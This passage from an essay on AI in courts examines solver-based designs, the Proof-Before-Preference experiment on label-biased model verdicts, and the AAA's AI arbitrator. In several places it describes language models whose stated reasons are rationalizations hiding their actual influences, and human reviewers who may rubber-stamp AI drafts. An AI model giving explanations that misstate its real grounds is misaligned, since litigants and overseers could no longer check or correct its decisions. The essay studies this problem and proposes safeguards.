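With this design, the passenger's name can change the outcome only by changing a statement in $T(x)$. If the court publishes the whole list with its decision, the passenger can check each statement against her own documents. Auditors who swap names can compare two short lists instead of searching two opinions for subtle differences.

Extraction errors can add up. If the model gets each of five facts right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right in $0.98^5 \approx 90\%$ of files. But these errors are usually easier to spot than a false account of someone's reasoning, because the facts can be checked against records. If the model wrongly records a delay as 170 minutes, for example, a reader can find the mistake by checking the airport's log.

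Defining the rules would take the most work. In *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) think mixed systems could represent how legal rules override one another, but they call defining every rule and exception for a whole legal system "a monumental undertaking". The system must also apply the law in force at the time of the events. In 2028, for example, a court might have to decide one claim under the old flight rules and another under the new ones.

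Linna and Linna also warn that language models struggle to judge whether everyday facts are true. For example, two witnesses may disagree about when an airline learned of a fault. The solver will work correctly from whichever account the model accepts, but the solver's trace won't show why the model accepted it.

### Writing down the evidence first

Where nobody has written formal rules, a court could still make a language model record the evidence before it picks a winner. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested such a procedure, called Proof-Before-Preference. Five small open models each compared two summaries of a document. In most of the tests, the summaries were paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. The researchers labeled each summary as written by a language model or by an older type of program, and sometimes swapped the labels.

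Under Proof-Before-Preference, the model first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support them. The procedure then locks the notes so the model can't edit them. The model scores each summary using only the notes, and the scores decide the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues compared this with asking the model for a verdict and a short explanation, and with asking it to consider the same four criteria without locking anything.

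In the main test, each model gave a verdict after seeing false labels, then learned the true labels and could change its verdict. In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text and checked whether the explanations praised that summary in ways that matched the padding.

| Procedure | Called a tie when there were no labels | Changed verdict after learning true labels | Explanations that matched the padding |
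|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with short explanation | About 0% | 76–85% | 30–55% |
| Four criteria, no lock | 71–84% | 76–82% | 48–70% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 82–94% | 5–22% | 15–26% |

When the models gave reasons under set headings but without the lock, they changed their verdicts about as often as when they gave only a short explanation, and padding influenced their explanations more. The lock made a large difference. The high rate of ties probably doesn't fully explain this, because models that used the criteria without a lock also called many ties but still changed most of their verdicts.

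The ties would be less useful to a court than to a researcher. As Linna and Linna point out, a judge has to deliver a judgment and can't answer that the matter is unclear. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof decides the case, and the model would have to apply it too.

The lock also lets a label influence the result in two ways. The models could see the labels while writing their notes, so a label could affect which passages they quoted. And in the prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print, the model writes both the notes and the scores with the labels still in view, so it might not follow the instruction to use "only" the notes. A court could enforce that instruction by giving the notes to a second model that never sees the file. An irrelevant detail could then change the verdict only by affecting the notes, just as it would have to affect $T(x)$ in a mixed system. Unlike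 a solver, though, the second model might weigh the notes for reasons it doesn't disclose.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about courts. The models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and judged summaries, not legal disputes. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs. They also say that ignoring irrelevant labels is necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

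### Deciding first, with a veto

Brożek and colleagues propose the reverse order, in which an "intuitive" module learns from past cases and proposes a result, and a "rational" module then works backwards from it, looking for a legal justification. They compare this to the ancient Greek method of analysis, in which a mathematician assumes the result and traces it back to something already known. If the rational module finds no justification, it can veto the result and have the intuitive module propose another, or the two modules can revise the proposal together.

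The reasons in such a system are rationalizations, but they have some influence on the result because the system rejects any result it can't justify. Frank thought judges worked this way too, and said they would drop a conclusion they couldn't support. If the intuitive module awarded €600 for the 2,000-kilometre flight, the rational module would find no rule that allowed it and block the award.

The veto is useless when the law supports either result. Suppose the intuitive module wrongly favours airlines in 40 out of 1,000 claims, and the rational module can justify 30 of them. It will block ten and write respectable reasons for the other 30. Brożek and colleagues envisage a rational module built on formal logic, which would limit what it could justify. A language model in that role would probably block fewer results, since it can write a plausible argument for almost anything.

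### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers private arbitrations, already offers an "AI arbitrator" for two-party disputes argued only on paper. The service started with construction cases and has since added commercial ones. Both parties must agree to use it, and filing a claim costs $2,500.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which the AI summarizes each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties check the summaries. The AI then identifies the key issues for a human arbitrator to review and edit, writes an analysis of each issue for the arbitrator to comment on, and drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the final award.

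The AI's part in this is closest to Proof-Before-Preference, because it works through the evidence and issues before it drafts a result. But the documents don't describe a lock or indicate that the draft award depends only on the earlier analyses, so the AI's stated reasons are not its decision procedure in the way a solver's trace is. The arbitrator's role is more like that of Brożek and colleagues' rational module, since the arbitrator receives a proposed result and has to decide whether it can stand.

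The American Arbitration Association says on its web page that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own". But under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalizes. The arbitrator can rewrite any part of it, but the award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. A busy arbitrator might approve a convincing draft that she would not have written herself.

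The losing party would find it hard to tell whether the arbitrator's review affected the award. The parties see the AI's summaries but not its analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't compare the draft with the final version. The rules also bar them from calling the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. They can request case documents, but the association decides which are confidential. If the association published how often arbitrators reverse the AI's preliminary decision, parties would at least know whether the review changes results.

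The AI's training raises a more basic problem. LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reports that developers used more than 1,500 past awards, chosen because awards with reasons show how arbitrators reach their conclusions. McKinsey, which helped build the system, says its developers also worked with arbitrators and industry experts to turn their knowledge into prompts, so that the tool would "reflect how arbitrators think".

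The system therefore learned about arbitrators' thinking only from their awards and from what they told the developers about their work. Both are stated reasons. If arbitrators rationalize, the system has learned from rationalizations, and it may reproduce the results of influences that arbitrators never mentioned in their awards.

### What counts as extraordinary?

The main objection to all these designs is that legal rules contain vague terms, and someone or something has to decide whether the facts fit them. The flight program reduces the whole argument about extraordinary circumstances to one input, $E$. The trace will correctly show that $E$ was false, but not what led a clerk or a language model to enter "false". The stated grounds for that entry can still differ from the actual ones.

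In *TAP Portugal v flightright* (2023), an airline had cancelled a flight because the co-pilot died in his hotel a few hours before departure. The Court of Justice held that dealing with unexpected staff absences is part of running an airline, so the death was not extraordinary, although many people would say it was. Before that ruling, a language model could have chosen either answer and written a respectable paragraph to support it, and the passenger's name could have determined which one it chose.

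Programmers can divide a vague term into narrower questions. The Court asks whether an event is part of an airline's normal activity and whether it is beyond the airline's control. If these were answered separately, the passenger would then know which question she lost on, but "normal activity" is still vague. Even terms that look precise can need interpretation. In *Germanwings v Henning* (2014), a plane touched down two hours and 58 minutes late and reached its parking position three hours and three minutes late. The Court had to decide when a flight "arrives", and chose the moment when the first door opens.

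Programmers can turn each ruling of this kind into another line of code, so the vague part can shrink. Legislators can shrink it too. The European Parliament wanted the reform to include a closed list of extraordinary circumstances, according to its research service, EPRS (2026). But the final list is open and, according to the Parliament's summary, includes natural disasters, war, bad weather and some strikes. The agreed text, published by the Council of the EU, leaves unlisted events to case-by-case assessment, and even a listed event doesn't automatically free the airline from paying.

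Legislators often have good reasons to leave terms vague. Linna and Linna explain that words such as "reasonable" and "fair" are meant to give courts discretion to avoid unjust results in cases nobody foresaw. A closed list of good causes for a late appeal would be easy to program, but a tenant with an excellent excuse that wasn't on it would lose.

### How much of a court's work is left?

A rule-based system can still decide many claims completely. Airlines sometimes refuse to pay when they have no excuse, and much of the work on benefits, taxes and fixed penalties is calculation from agreed facts. Linna and Linna likewise think the two best uses of AI in courts are handling simple, repetitive cases and acting as a "sparring partner" for experts in complex ones.

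The design also helps when only part of a claim is vague. Suppose airlines plead extraordinary circumstances in 300 of 1,000 claims, and the other facts are undisputed. If a hidden influence changes the answer on whether the circumstances were extraordinary in 5% of those 300 claims, it changes 15 outcomes. If a language model decided all 1,000 claims freely and the rate were still 5%, 50 outcomes would change. With this design, the court would also know which 300 files to audit.

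But the cases that reach appeal courts are more likely to be ones that precise rules don't settle. Even the British Nationality Act requires people who apply for naturalization to be "of good character", which no chain of definitions can establish. In a custody dispute, almost everything depends on the best interests of the child. A program could use that standard as its only rule and faithfully report that it had applied it, but the losing parent still wouldn't know why the child is going to live with the other parent.
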